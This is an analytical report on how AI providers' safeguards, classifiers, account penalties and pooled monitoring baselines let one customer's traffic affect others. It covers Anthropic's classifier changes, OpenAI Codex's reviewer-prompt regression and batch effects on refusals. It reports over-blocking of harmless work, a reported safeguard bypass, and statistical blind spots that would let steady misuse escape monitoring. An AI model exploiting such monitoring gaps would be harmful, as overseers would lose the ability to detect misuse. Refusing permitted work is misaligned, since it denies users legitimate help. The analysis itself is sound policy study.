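Before the relaunch, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour the Amazon researchers had reported. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique they reported in over 99% of cases, but it did not publish the number of attempts behind this figure or the block rate for variations on the technique. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards before and after the change, and Anthropic says they found both versions extraordinarily strong.

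The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this increase but did not quantify it. Even an increase of 0.1 percentage points would mean 1,000 more fallbacks per million harmless coding requests. Anthropic lists debugging among the benign uses it does not intend to block.

This is the clearest documented case of contamination among these events, but it fits the definition only broadly. The researchers were testing the safeguards, and Anthropic hasn't said whether they worked through an ordinary customer account. Anthropic also developed the new classifier in close cooperation with government officials while the export controls were in force. It considered the bypass minor, so without government pressure it might have made a smaller change, or none.

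It is also unclear how much the change improved safety. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it, and Anthropic's tests had shown that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a draft scale that rates bypasses from 0 to 4. A bypass scores 0 if it gives an attacker nothing beyond the tools already available, and by Anthropic's description the Amazon technique would probably have scored 0. A reason to fix it anyway is that a safety margin with known holes gives less warning of the next, more serious technique.

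Anthropic intends to use the scale to decide how strongly to respond to new bypasses. That could limit this kind of contamination if minor findings no longer led to changes for everyone, but Anthropic has made a commitment only for the most severe bypasses, for which it promises to start deploying countermeasures immediately. It has also invited security researchers to submit bypasses of Fable 5. If many reports led to stricter classifiers, false positives could accumulate.

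Anthropic promised to reduce the false positives but set no date. It released the next version, Fable 5.1, on 1 September with new safeguards for enterprise customers (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

### The August revision for biology

In biology, Anthropic loosened its filter instead. Fable 5's first biology classifier blocked almost every biology query. On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a narrower one, which reduced biology-related fallbacks across its products by about 85% in the company's tests.

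Anthropic did this by changing the classifier's rules rather than just raising a threshold. Its staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, which defines allowed and blocked content, and described harmless uses in more detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, created new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier.

Fable 5 now answers many more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and gives doctors and nurses more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to another model, now the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A health information service may therefore have seen nearly all its fallbacks stop, while a company that designs drugs may have seen little improvement.

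Anthropic checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content and on research that could serve good or bad ends. It did not publish the share of harmful requests that the classifier misses, before or after the update, and that share can't be worked out from the 85% drop in fallbacks. Suppose that 10,000 biology requests used to fall back each day, 10 of them harmful, and that the new classifier flags 1,490 of the harmless ones. If it still catches all 10 harmful requests, fallbacks drop to 1,500, or by 85%. If it catches only 5, they drop to 1,495, still about 85%. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the drop comes from the classifier being more accurate and how much from it being more lenient.

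There is no sign that one customer's traffic prompted the revision, and Anthropic had said at launch that it hoped to narrow these safeguards soon. Customers' traffic could still have played a part, because one stated purpose of the 30-day records was to find false positives. If Anthropic used the records to decide where to loosen the classifier, some customers' requests improved the service for others. That would also be contamination under this report's definition, which covers helpful as well as harmful changes.

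### The case for an early release

Anthropic defends the wide margin by saying that waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed the launch by "weeks or months". The revised classifier arrived 59 days after the launch, which is consistent with this claim, although the suspension took up 19 of those days and may have slowed the work. Anthropic had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before the launch, so it had not simply neglected the problem. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Goldman that the company knew it would block some harmless requests at first but wanted to make the model available, safely, as soon as it could.

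The fallback strengthens this defence. A biologist whose question went to Opus 4.8 got an answer from Anthropic's next most capable model, so biology customers were roughly as well off as they would have been without the launch. Customers in most other fields got a better model about two months sooner than if Anthropic had waited for the August classifier.

The defence is weaker for the stricter coding classifier, because Anthropic added it to a model already on sale. But customers had used the earlier version for only three days, so few can have come to depend on it.

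A safety margin can also be wider than necessary. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the release but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic had to choose between blocking nearly all biology and delaying the model only if every customer had to have the same setting. It planned exceptions for some vetted biology researchers, but at launch it expected to enrol only a small number.

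### Two faults in OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI uses a similar fallback in Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model the company classified as "High" in cybersecurity capability. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a post on a developer's blog, describes how classifiers monitor each session and send suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity.

On 12 February, a paying user noticed that Codex had become slower and its answers felt different. The user switched on logging and found that a response had come from GPT-5.2. The user's forum post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), adds that the problem returned on a later day, even after OpenAI had verified the account for security work. The cause appears to have been a bug that made OpenAI's system wrongly flag people for cyber abuse. One user's log can't show how many people the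 rerouting affected or how long it lasted.

This incident is not evidence of contamination, because a bug in the flagging would have rerouted these users whatever other customers were doing. Later reports are more relevant, because they suggest that complaints can influence OpenAI's shared classifiers as well as Anthropic's. In April, a developer complained about a flag during routine user-interface work. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* quotes OpenAI's representatives as replying, "This will help us tune our classifier".

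The July incident involved a different safeguard. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-review, a feature OpenAI had added to Codex in April. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and asks the user before it does anything outside. With Auto-review, a separate AI agent approves or denies these actions instead of the user. The agent judges them using written instructions called the review prompt, so new wording can change its decisions for everyone who receives the update.

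According to *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, a later post on the same blog, OpenAI shipped a new prompt for the reviewing agent (also called Guardian) on 9 July, in version 0.144.0 of Codex's command-line program. The post reports that the agent began to treat ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. OpenAI restored the old policy on 13 July in version 0.144.2. Its release note, as quoted in the post, attributed the rollback to "a prompting regression", meaning that the new prompt had made the reviewer worse. The note confirms the fault but not the post's examples of blocked actions.

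A user whose work suddenly stopped might have struggled to find out why. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026), a page on a software release tracker, confirms the date, but its changelog lists only the program's move from a test version to a stable one.

False alarms from this reviewer can quickly stop a task. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex abandons what it is doing after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. If the reviewer wrongly denied one harmless action in five, 50 reviews of harmless actions would produce ten denials on average, enough to stop the task. OpenAI has not published the actual rate of wrong denials for those four days.

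This was also OpenAI's own error, not the result of another customer's conduct. The new prompt seems to have come with the software update, since a later update removed it. If so, it affected only people who had installed the new version and used Auto-review. Customers can't avoid a change to Fable 5's classifiers by putting off an update, because the classifiers run on the provider's side and a change applies to everyone's next request.

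## When can one user's misuse restrict everyone on the same account?

When Anthropic tightened Claude Fable 5's classifier, the change affected every customer. A penalty on one account affects fewer people but can be more severe, because the provider may cut off everyone who uses the model through that account. All the pupils using a homework app could lose access because one of them kept asking how to grow dangerous bacteria.

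### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, describes how OpenAI has classified requests by risk since it introduced GPT-5 in 2025. If an organisation repeatedly reaches high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the risky requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model, so requests from all its end users fail. The steps were the same in June 2026 as in November, but OpenAI has not said how many requests count as "repeatedly".

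The week's notice is useful only if the organisation can find the person responsible. Safety identifiers help with this. If a customer attaches one to each request, OpenAI can hold back a suspicious user's answers until it has checked them. When it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks only that identifier. For now, it applies these restrictions only to risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

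OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra includes a milder penalty, the more cautious refusal boundary described earlier, for users OpenAI considers potentially high risk. OpenAI doesn't explain who counts as the user when thousands of people share an account without identifiers, but it can hardly single out one person if it can't tell them apart.

For models with strong cybersecurity abilities, the loss of access is temporary. If suspicious activity passes set thresholds and the organisation has no identifiers for its end users, OpenAI may suspend access for the whole organisation. If each end user has a unique identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the person concerned, after human review and warnings. It is unclear whether an organisation without identifiers also gets a review and warnings first. The seven days here appear to be the length of the suspension, not a period of notice,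 since OpenAI tells customers to contact support if they need access back sooner.

An appeal against a seven-day suspension is of little use unless it is decided quickly. For account warnings and closures in general, OpenAI asks customers to use the link in the notification email, explain why the decision was wrong, and give the dates of any suspected break-in. It doesn't guarantee that a review will restore the account, and it gives no deadline for its reply.

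### Why a large platform can expect flags every week

Suppose an app has 50,000 end users who act independently, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a flag in any given week. The chance of a week with no flags at all is

(1 − 1/10,000)^50,000 ≈ 0.7%

so at least one flag is 99.3% likely, and the app should expect about five. A firm with 500 equally well-behaved users would get a flag in only 4.9% of weeks.

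OpenAI's procedure requires more than a single flag, but larger customers are still more likely to lose access. Under a crude version of the rule, a flag in one week brings a warning and a flag in the next week ends access. In any two consecutive weeks, the large app would have a 98.7% chance of losing access, and the small firm a 0.24% chance.

A rule based on the share of users who trigger flags would have the opposite bias. If the limit were 0.1% of users in a week, a single flag would put the small firm over it, because one user in 500 is 0.2%. The large app would need more than 50 flags, which would practically never happen at this rate. OpenAI hasn't said publicly which kind of rule it uses, so a customer can't work out whether growth makes a suspension more or less likely.

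End users can influence one another, so their flags may come in bursts. A jailbreak that spreads through a school's group chat could produce ten flags in an afternoon. If an account averaged five flags a week, but they came in random bursts of ten, 39% of weeks would have at least ten flags and the rest would have none. With the same average and independent users, only 3.2% of weeks would reach ten.

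Some flags will also be mistakes. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 reports a test of the slower of its two biology classifiers on deliberately difficult examples. The classifier caught 83.8% of the dangerous ones, but only 64.7% of its flags were correct, so about one in three was a false alarm. OpenAI accepted this because it put more weight on catching dangerous content than on avoiding false alarms. The error rate on ordinary traffic could be quite different, and OpenAI doesn't say how it keeps mistaken flags from counting towards a warning. If they do count, a large biology platform could get a warning without any misuse.

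### Accounts within accounts

Many companies reach a model through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to several providers. The provider may then be two or three businesses away from the person typing.

According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, when a customer of this gateway doesn't label its end users, all of the customer's requests reach the provider under one identity, so a block that one end user triggers can affect the whole account. If the customer sends a code for each person, OpenRouter combines it with other identifying information into a scrambled code for providers that require one. This should also keep OpenRouter's customers separate from one another, because each account has its own identity even without codes for its users.

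Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a similar arrangement at another gateway. Customers have to supply a code, which Vercel forwards to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta and keeps the same if a request moves to a different provider.

These codes work only if every business in the chain passes them on. A company might sell a tutoring tool to 200 schools through one account. If it sends one code per school, a block triggered by one pupil cuts off the whole school. To prevent this, each school's software has to send a separate code for each pupil, and the company has to forward it. If any business drops the codes, the provider sees everyone who uses the service through that business as one user.

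In such chains, an account penalty for one business's misuse can also restrict other businesses. A provider could also act against the supplier or gateway itself. OpenAI warns that an organisation can lose access after repeated violations, and the warning makes no exception for resellers.

A platform also needs a way to stop a bad user in its own software. OpenRouter lets organisations register their end users and later mark them as inactive, but marking a user inactive doesn't block their requests.

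### The limits of safety identifiers

Identifiers are optional, but when OpenAI introduced them, it said it might revoke access for developers who declined to use them after repeated requests for harmful biological information.

Identifiers also do little to stop a blocked person from coming back. OpenAI sees only a code, so someone who opens a new account with the app may get a new code and a clean record. OpenAI leaves it to the customer to prevent this. Its general safety advice suggests requiring users to log in, and says asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI suggests a session code, which a visitor could probably replace by starting a new session.

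OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so mistakes are hard to undo. A customer could give a wrongly blocked person a new identifier, but OpenAI also looks for developers who try to get around its safeguards, and it might mistake the correction for evasion.

Misuse of a stolen key may also restrict everyone on an account. In *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a company says OpenAI deactivated the account it used for three small demonstrations on its website. The company suspects that someone had stolen one of its keys. Outsiders can't check this story, but a thief has no reason to attach the company's end-user identifiers to requests, so the misuse would look like the company's own and OpenAI would have no end user to block.

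OpenAI can end access for an entire organisation if enough of its end users break the rules, even if the organisation labels every request correctly.

### Customers whose data the provider doesn't store

Zero data retention doesn't exempt a customer from these penalties, although it can leave gaps in longer-term monitoring. OpenAI screens these customers' traffic for biological and chemical risks and can act on what it finds. For cybersecurity, OpenAI adds blocks on their individual requests, which can take effect partway through an answer. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may restrict one identifier or the whole organisation, as it would for other customers.

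To apply such a threshold, OpenAI presumably keeps some count of past flags after discarding the text that triggered them. This could make an appeal harder, because OpenAI could not reread the conversation and the customer would need its own records to show that a flag was wrong.

Microsoft exempts customers with modified monitoring from human review, but automated systems may still check their traffic as it passes through. If these systems find signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access and ask it to accept human review to reduce the risk of further limits. One group of abusive end users could therefore reduce the privacy of the customer's other users, even if nobody loses access.

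### Whom other providers penalise

The main providers can all act against a whole customer, but they differ in how clearly they offer to act against one end user instead.

| Service | Who loses access | Can the penalty fall on one end user? | Steps before a full cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, general procedure | Organisation | Yes, with identifiers | Error and warning, then usually seven days |
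| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Organisation, temporarily | Yes, with identifiers | Review and warnings for end users; unclear for organisations |
| Anthropic | Organisation or account | Possibly, but not promised | Warnings based on the whole account |
| Google's Gemini API | Customer | No documented option | Email, usage limits or temporary suspension |
| Microsoft | Account or subscription | No documented option | Usually a chance to explain or fix the problem |
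| OpenRouter | Customer's account, if it sends no user codes | Yes, if the provider acts on the codes | Depends on the provider |

Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* states that warnings to API customers, who connect their own software to Claude, depend on violations across the entire account. If Anthropic puts an organisation on hold for unusual activity, a member whose own account is in good standing can ask for a review. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* makes end-user codes optional and says they help it pinpoint violations. Vercel promises more on the providers' behalf, telling customers that action will target the code instead of all their traffic.

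Anthropic also has a milder penalty. *Our Approach to User Safety* describes "enhanced safety filters", which make Anthropic's detection models more sensitive for people who repeatedly break the rules. Anthropic may remove these filters after a period with few or no violations. The document doesn't specify whether a business account with thousands of end users can count as one user. If it can, repeated violations by some end users would expose everyone else on the account to more false positives, just as a lower threshold would.

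Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals in the same period and overturned 42,000 bans, or about one for every nine appeals. These totals don't separate business accounts from personal ones, and they include bans for reasons such as signing up from an unsupported country, so they can't show how many people lost access because of someone else's conduct.

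Google monitors the Gemini API by project, the unit under which a developer groups its work, and may have its staff review a project with consistently suspicious activity. For serious violations, it may permanently close a customer's access to the API and other Google services. Google provides a link for appeals when it contacts a customer about a suspension or closure.

In *Feature request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a voice app developer asks Google for a way to label individual users. The app streams speech straight from people's phones to Gemini, so the developer can't realistically check each sentence first. The developer says Google can isolate abuse only by project, which leaves the whole app at risk from one user. The developer also asks Google to build each user's label into the temporary pass that the phone receives, so that the user can't fake the label.

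Microsoft usually gives customers a chance to explain or fix the abuse and prevent it from happening again, unless it is severe or recurring. Microsoft may slow down or suspend the account or subscription where it detected the abuse. A company with several subscriptions might therefore keep part of its service running, although Microsoft doesn't promise this.

### The case for collective penalties

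A collective penalty is hard on harmless end users, but it gives the customer a reason to police its own service. The customer can often do this better than the provider because it may know a user's name, payment details and reasons for using the app, while the provider sees only a scrambled code.

The difference in incentives can be large. Suppose the app with 50,000 users earns $2 a week from each of them. If the provider blocked only the five people flagged in a given week, the app would lose $10 in weekly revenue and have little reason to spend money on prevention. If the app instead faced a 10% chance of losing all access for a week, its expected loss would be $10,000, and screening that halved this risk would be worth up to $5,000 a week.

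Providers expect customers to help control misuse by their own users. Anthropic advises customers to warn, slow down or suspend users who repeatedly break its rules. Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services requires channels for reporting abuse and strong checks on users' identities.

The incentive can also make customers too cautious. A small company that fears losing its whole service may block every question about bacteria, including those from biology students, because another flag would hurt it more than refusing a harmless question. The app's users would then get more refusals, while the provider's false-positive rate would look unchanged.

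Customers also need to know what they did wrong. In *Clearer Warning Messages When Requests Exceed the Scope of Information*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer objects that OpenAI cuts developers off without information or dialogue over requests the model had answered normally. The developer argues that the end user should get a refusal instead. The complaint is reasonable for borderline requests, since customers can't learn from flags they never see. It is less convincing when someone keeps rewording a dangerous request until the model answers, because refusals alone would let that person keep trying.

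OpenAI has improved the information it gives customers. By November 2026, its guide pointed developers to a way to send warnings and deactivation notices about a single identifier to their own support or investigation teams. The June version didn't mention this. Such notices make a collective penalty easier to defend, because a customer that receives one and keeps the user has chosen to do so. A company whose key was stolen, or that first learns of a problem when its service stops, had no such choice, and the threat of suspension can't have influenced how it dealt with that user.

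## What goes wrong when monitoring baselines are pooled?

A provider usually reviews or penalises an account because its activity looks unusual. If the provider pools all its customers' traffic to decide what is usual, one customer's traffic can change which other customers come under suspicion.

### From flags to an alert

A simple monitoring baseline starts with a statistic for each account, such as the share of its requests that a safety classifier flags (its flag rate). The provider collects these rates for a few weeks and calculates a normal range. It might set the upper limit at the mean plus three standard deviations, a standard deviation being a measure of how widely the rates spread around their mean. With a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the limit is 2.5%. An account above the limit triggers an alert, and a person or a slower automated system reviews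 it.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, similarly describes a traditional approach in which providers combine classifier results into a measure such as a violation rate and use it to find harmful users. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI don't publish how they set the limit, or whether they calculate a range from pooled traffic. The two errors described below follow from the statistics, but nobody seems to have published measurements of either on a live service.

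A high flag rate can also come from harmless use. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compared Anthropic's classifier flags on 500,000 Claude.ai conversations with a model's ratings of how worrying the conversations were. The two measures broadly agreed, but the classifiers often wrongly flagged advice on CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A recruitment site could therefore have a flag rate well above average even if none of its users were abusive.

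### How one large customer moves the range

In this example, a provider cuts its traffic into equal blocks and measures the flag rate in each, so a customer with 10% of the traffic supplies 10% of the blocks. The existing customers' rates follow a bell curve with the mean and standard deviation given above. The table shows how the upper limit changes when one large customer joins, either a security firm with a steady flag rate of 6% or an invoice-sorting company with a steady rate of 1%.

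| Traffic mix | Limit from mean and standard deviation | Limit from medians |
|---|---|---|
| Existing customers only | 2.50% | 2.50% |
| Security firm at 10% | 6.22% | 2.79% |
| Invoice company at 40% | 2.16% | 1.47% |

The security firm raises the mean only to 1.5%, but it has a much larger effect on the spread. In squared percentage points, the variance becomes

0.9 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.1 × (6 − 1)² ≈ 2.48

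and its square root, the new standard deviation, is about 1.57 percentage points, three times the old one. If criminals now take over a small shop's account and its flag rate climbs to 4%, no alert follows, though the old limit would have caught it.

The security firm is also inside the new range. A customer with a steady flag rate and at least a tenth of the blocks can never exceed a limit of three standard deviations, however high its rate is, because its own traffic widens the range enough to include it. A provider that relied on this rule alone could not detect steady misuse by its largest customers.

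The invoice company has the opposite effect. Its blocks are all at the mean, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.39 percentage points and the limit to 2.16%. A chemistry tutoring service with a steady rate of 2.2%, previously within the range, now triggers an alert even though its pupils are asking the same questions as before. Among the existing customers' blocks, the share above the limit rises from 0.13% to 1%, so reviewers get more than seven times as many alerts from the same traffic.

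Statisticians often recommend medians when a few extreme values distort an average. The last column uses the median instead of the mean. It also replaces the standard deviation with the median distance from that median, multiplied by 1.48 so that the two methods agree when the data follow a bell curve. The security firm now raises the limit only to 2.79%, and the hijacked shop still triggers an alert, although the security firm also triggers one every time.

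Medians do worse, however, against the invoice company. With 40% of the blocks exactly at 1%, the median distance shrinks enough to lower the limit to 1.47%, and about 17% of the existing customers' blocks exceed it. If the company supplied half the blocks, the range would have no width. Real customers vary a little from day to day, so the range would keep some width, but a median gives little protection against a large customer whose blocks are very uniform.

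Counting every account once, whatever its size, weakens both effects. Among 100 accounts, the security firm would raise the ordinary limit to 3.16% and the invoice company would lower it to 2.49%. But small accounts have erratic flag rates. An account with 50 requests exceeds 2.5% if two or more are flagged, which happens about 9% of the time when each request has a 1% chance of a flag. A customer with many accounts would also count many times.

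Rankings depend on the pool even more directly. Microsoft (2024) described a tool that helps a customer find abusive people among its own end users, using either a score threshold or a top-N list. In a top-20 list, the person in twentieth place drops off when a more abusive user appears, and in a quiet week the list could fill up with people who have done very little wrong.

These examples involve honest customers, but someone could also shift a baseline that learns from traffic on purpose.

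### What providers publish about monitoring across accounts

A normal range set for single accounts can miss misuse spread across many of them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts had over 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of roughly 670 each, which might not look unusual for a business. Many of the prompts would have seemed harmless individually. The pattern appeared when variations of the same prompt, all aimed at the same narrow ability, arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts.

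Anthropic identified DeepSeek's accounts partly through their coordinated timing and shared payment methods, and it has built tools to detect coordinated groups of accounts. These tools don't need a normal range for each account's flag rate, but they can still affect bystanders. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Those customers may not have known what else was passing through the accounts they used.

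Until a provider finds such accounts, their activity is also included in its baseline for normal traffic. If the provider counts each account once, 24,000 accounts with similar habits could shift the baseline far more than one company with the same total traffic.

Clio is Anthropic's system for finding patterns across many users. A model summarises each conversation, software groups summaries with similar meanings, and another model gives each group a title and description. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, authorised staff can trace a group back to its accounts. Tamkin and colleagues describe a large group in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation found that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them.

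This method could also cause contamination, because Clio forms its groups from the whole sample. An honest marketing agency that asks for similar keywords could be grouped with the spammers and draw attention it would not otherwise get. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that automatic bans based on groups could hit innocent users. In 2024, Anthropic took no automated action based on Clio's groups alone, and staff reviewed suspicious groups first. Clio is also poorly suited to detecting rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns that many conversations share.

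Sumers and colleagues introduced hierarchical summarisation, which usually examines one user at a time. A model condenses each exchange into a few hundred tokens (short pieces of text), then reads hundreds of these summaries and reports on the user's overall activity. This can reveal a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Each click looks like ordinary website testing, so a count of flagged requests would probably stay low.

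The model compares the activity with a written description of harms and is also told to report other obvious harms. The comparison doesn't use other customers' flag rates, so neither pooling error applies directly. Human reviewers checked summaries of single exchanges and found 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge harm. However, the reports that lead to a review cover whole users. Sumers and colleagues found these reports reliable in practice but published no error rate for them.

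Microsoft scores each Azure customer's pattern of use. The score reflects the frequency and severity of harmful content, trends, and signs of intent such as repeated jailbreak attempts. Microsoft's description doesn't mention a comparison with other customers. If the scoring rules and the cut-off are fixed, one customer's traffic can't change another's result. But Microsoft doesn't explain how it chose the cut-off, and if it based the cut-off on all customers' scores, each customer's result would still depend partly on the others' traffic.

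### Customers missing from the sample

A pooled baseline can also go wrong because it omits some customers. When Tamkin and colleagues wrote, Anthropic's safety runs of Clio covered consumer conversations and a subset of the traffic that businesses sent directly to Anthropic. The runs excluded certain accounts, including trusted organisations with zero data retention. Tamkin and colleagues don't mention customers who reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Anthropic said in 2025 that its offline monitoring for Claude Opus 4 covered all platforms, with some technical differences, but was "subject to retention and privacy constraints".

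OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, but excludes the content of customers approved for zero data retention or modified monitoring. The logs can also hold classifier results, and OpenAI doesn't make clear whether it keeps those results for these customers. If it does, they could still count towards a baseline of flag rates, but not towards one built from the content itself. Microsoft warns customers with modified monitoring that its detection of abuse "may be less accurate" without human review.

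The missing customers are unlikely to be a random sample, because they need approval and many work in regulated fields such as health care and finance. Suppose they send 30% of all traffic and have an average flag rate of 2%, perhaps because medical questions trigger the filters, while everyone else averages 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points in both groups. A baseline built without the missing customers has a limit of 2.5%, and if the provider applies that limit to them, 16% of their blocks exceed it. Including them would raise the limit to 3.33% and reduce that share to 0.4%, but it would also make misuse among the other customers harder to detect.

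The missing customers might equally have lower flag rates than the rest, and leaving them out would then make the range too high for them. Outsiders can't tell which is true, and a provider that has discarded the records may not know either.

Anthropic narrowed this gap in June 2026 with its 30-day retention rule for models of Fable 5's class. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get through. Existing terms still apply to older models, so the traffic available for a baseline still differs between models.

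The gap has since partly reopened. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse and alerts the customer's staff. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and its successors with zero data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits zero retention mainly to a company's internal applications, though certain products built on Claude may extend it to their business customers.

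OpenAI is taking a similar approach. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its earlier safety systems for these customers assessed each interaction separately. A new system, Private Safety Processing, detects patterns across related interactions, while the content stays in storage the customer controls or under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of a detected problem, unless the customer chooses to share more.

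Both systems let the provider's software examine more than one request at a time without giving its staff access to the text. Neither company says in its announcement whether it would also use statistics from customer-held data in a baseline for all customers. If not, the pooled baseline will still exclude these customers, even though the provider monitors them more closely than before.

### Judging each customer against its own pattern

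An alternative is to compare each customer with its own past. The GDELT Project, which analyses news coverage from around the world, proposes this in an undated post, *A Vision For The Future Of LLM Trust & Safety*. It complains that safety filters block news stories about discrimination and vulnerable groups, but gives no error rates. It wants providers to study each customer's "pattern of life", as cloud companies do when they look for hacked machines, instead of filtering each answer in isolation. For example, a surge in visitors to an online shop may be good news, but a personnel database that suddenly sends data to unknown addresses in Russia needs immediate attention.

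In the post's example, a newsroom with a violation rate of 10% might be allowed to continue, but a sudden rise would prompt a human review. If each customer's limit were set three standard deviations above its own average, the newsroom's limit would be 13%, assuming a standard deviation of one percentage point. A customer-service app with an average of 2% and a standard deviation of 0.3 points would have a limit of 2.9%. That limit would detect a doubling of the app's rate to 4%, but the pooled limit of 6.22% in the example above would not.

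The main objection to separate baselines is that a customer who misuses the service from the start gets a baseline that hides it. A fraud operation with a steady violation rate of 10% would look just like the newsroom, and neither would ever trigger an alert. The GDELT Project suggests a much lower tolerance for new customers, blocking nearly all violating answers until the customer earns a better reputation. That would limit the damage, but a new newsroom would face the same blocks. Because its violation rate would give the provider no reason to trust it more than the fraudsters, someone would have to look at what the two customers were writing.

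In the copying campaigns against Claude, when Anthropic banned one account, a new one took its place, and the replacement would have had little history to compare its behavior with. Thousands of accounts could also each behave consistently while together breaking the rules.

Small customers send too few requests to give a reliable baseline. If a customer sends 100 requests a week and has a true flag rate of 1%, the weekly rate has a standard deviation of about one percentage point from chance alone. The limit would be about 4%, so misuse could nearly quadruple the rate before anyone noticed. A provider could steady the estimate by borrowing from other customers' data, but this would bring back some pooling.

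A customer's history also cannot make a dangerous answer safe. The proposal is better suited to offensive language in news reports than to instructions for a biological weapon, where a single answer could do serious harm without visibly changing the account's rate. A provider would still need to check every request for such content.

The method is most useful when an honest customer's account is stolen, because the thief's activity stands out against a record of normal use. Anthropic reports that some recent misuse involved stolen business credentials, and that such theft is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Detection is harder for customers with zero data retention, since the provider has no stored conversations to compare with the thief's. The rolling window in Anthropic's new system would supply that history, and the system looks specifically for signs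 of stolen credentials.

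## Can other customers' traffic change the model's own refusals?

A model's weights stay fixed between updates, but other customers' traffic can still affect its refusals in two ways. The provider's hardware processes many customers' requests together, which slightly alters the arithmetic behind each answer. The provider may also train the next version of the model on what people wrote and how they rated the answers. Joint processing seems to have a very small effect on refusals. Training on ratings has produced much larger changes, though in behaviour other than refusing.

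### How a batch alters the arithmetic

GPUs, the chips that run most large models, store numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two fours first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

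Providers save money by processing requests in batches. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the size of a batch affects the order in which numbers are added. The serving software chooses a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on the GPU, and settings to suit the batch size. It may split a long sum into several parts for one batch and leave it whole for another. Each choice groups the additions differently, which can change the rounding, so a burst of traffic from one customer can alter the rounding in the calculations behind another customer's answer.

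In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified varying load as the main reason nearly all language model services give inconsistent answers. The developers of SGLang, an open-source serving program, measured the inconsistency on an 8-billion-parameter model in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Running one prompt 50 times in batches of different sizes produced three or four different answers, depending on the kernels. Another test, which batched prompts of different lengths cut from the same long text, produced up to 18.

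Many such differences affect only the wording. But a model writes one token at a time, and an early token can determine the rest of the answer. If "I" (as in "I can't help with that") and "Here" are almost equally likely as the first word, a rounding difference may determine whether the model refuses or answers. Xin and colleagues found that a change in load alone altered SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%.

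In most models, each answer depends mathematically only on its own prompt. The other requests in the batch affect the rounding through their number and lengths, not their subject, so a poetry website and a malware analyst with the same volume of traffic would have the same effect. A customer would find it hard to use this effect to remove a particular refusal, and there is no obvious reason for rounding to remove more refusals than it adds.

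### Measured effects on refusals

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested refusals directly in four linked studies.

| What the study varied | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 3 models, 31,410 records | Safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases, capability labels in 0.14% |
| Batch size, with more models | 15 models, 127,224 records | Safety and capability labels changed about equally often |
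| Which requests shared a batch | 14,250 records | No overall effect, but the study could detect only changes of 4.7 percentage points or more |
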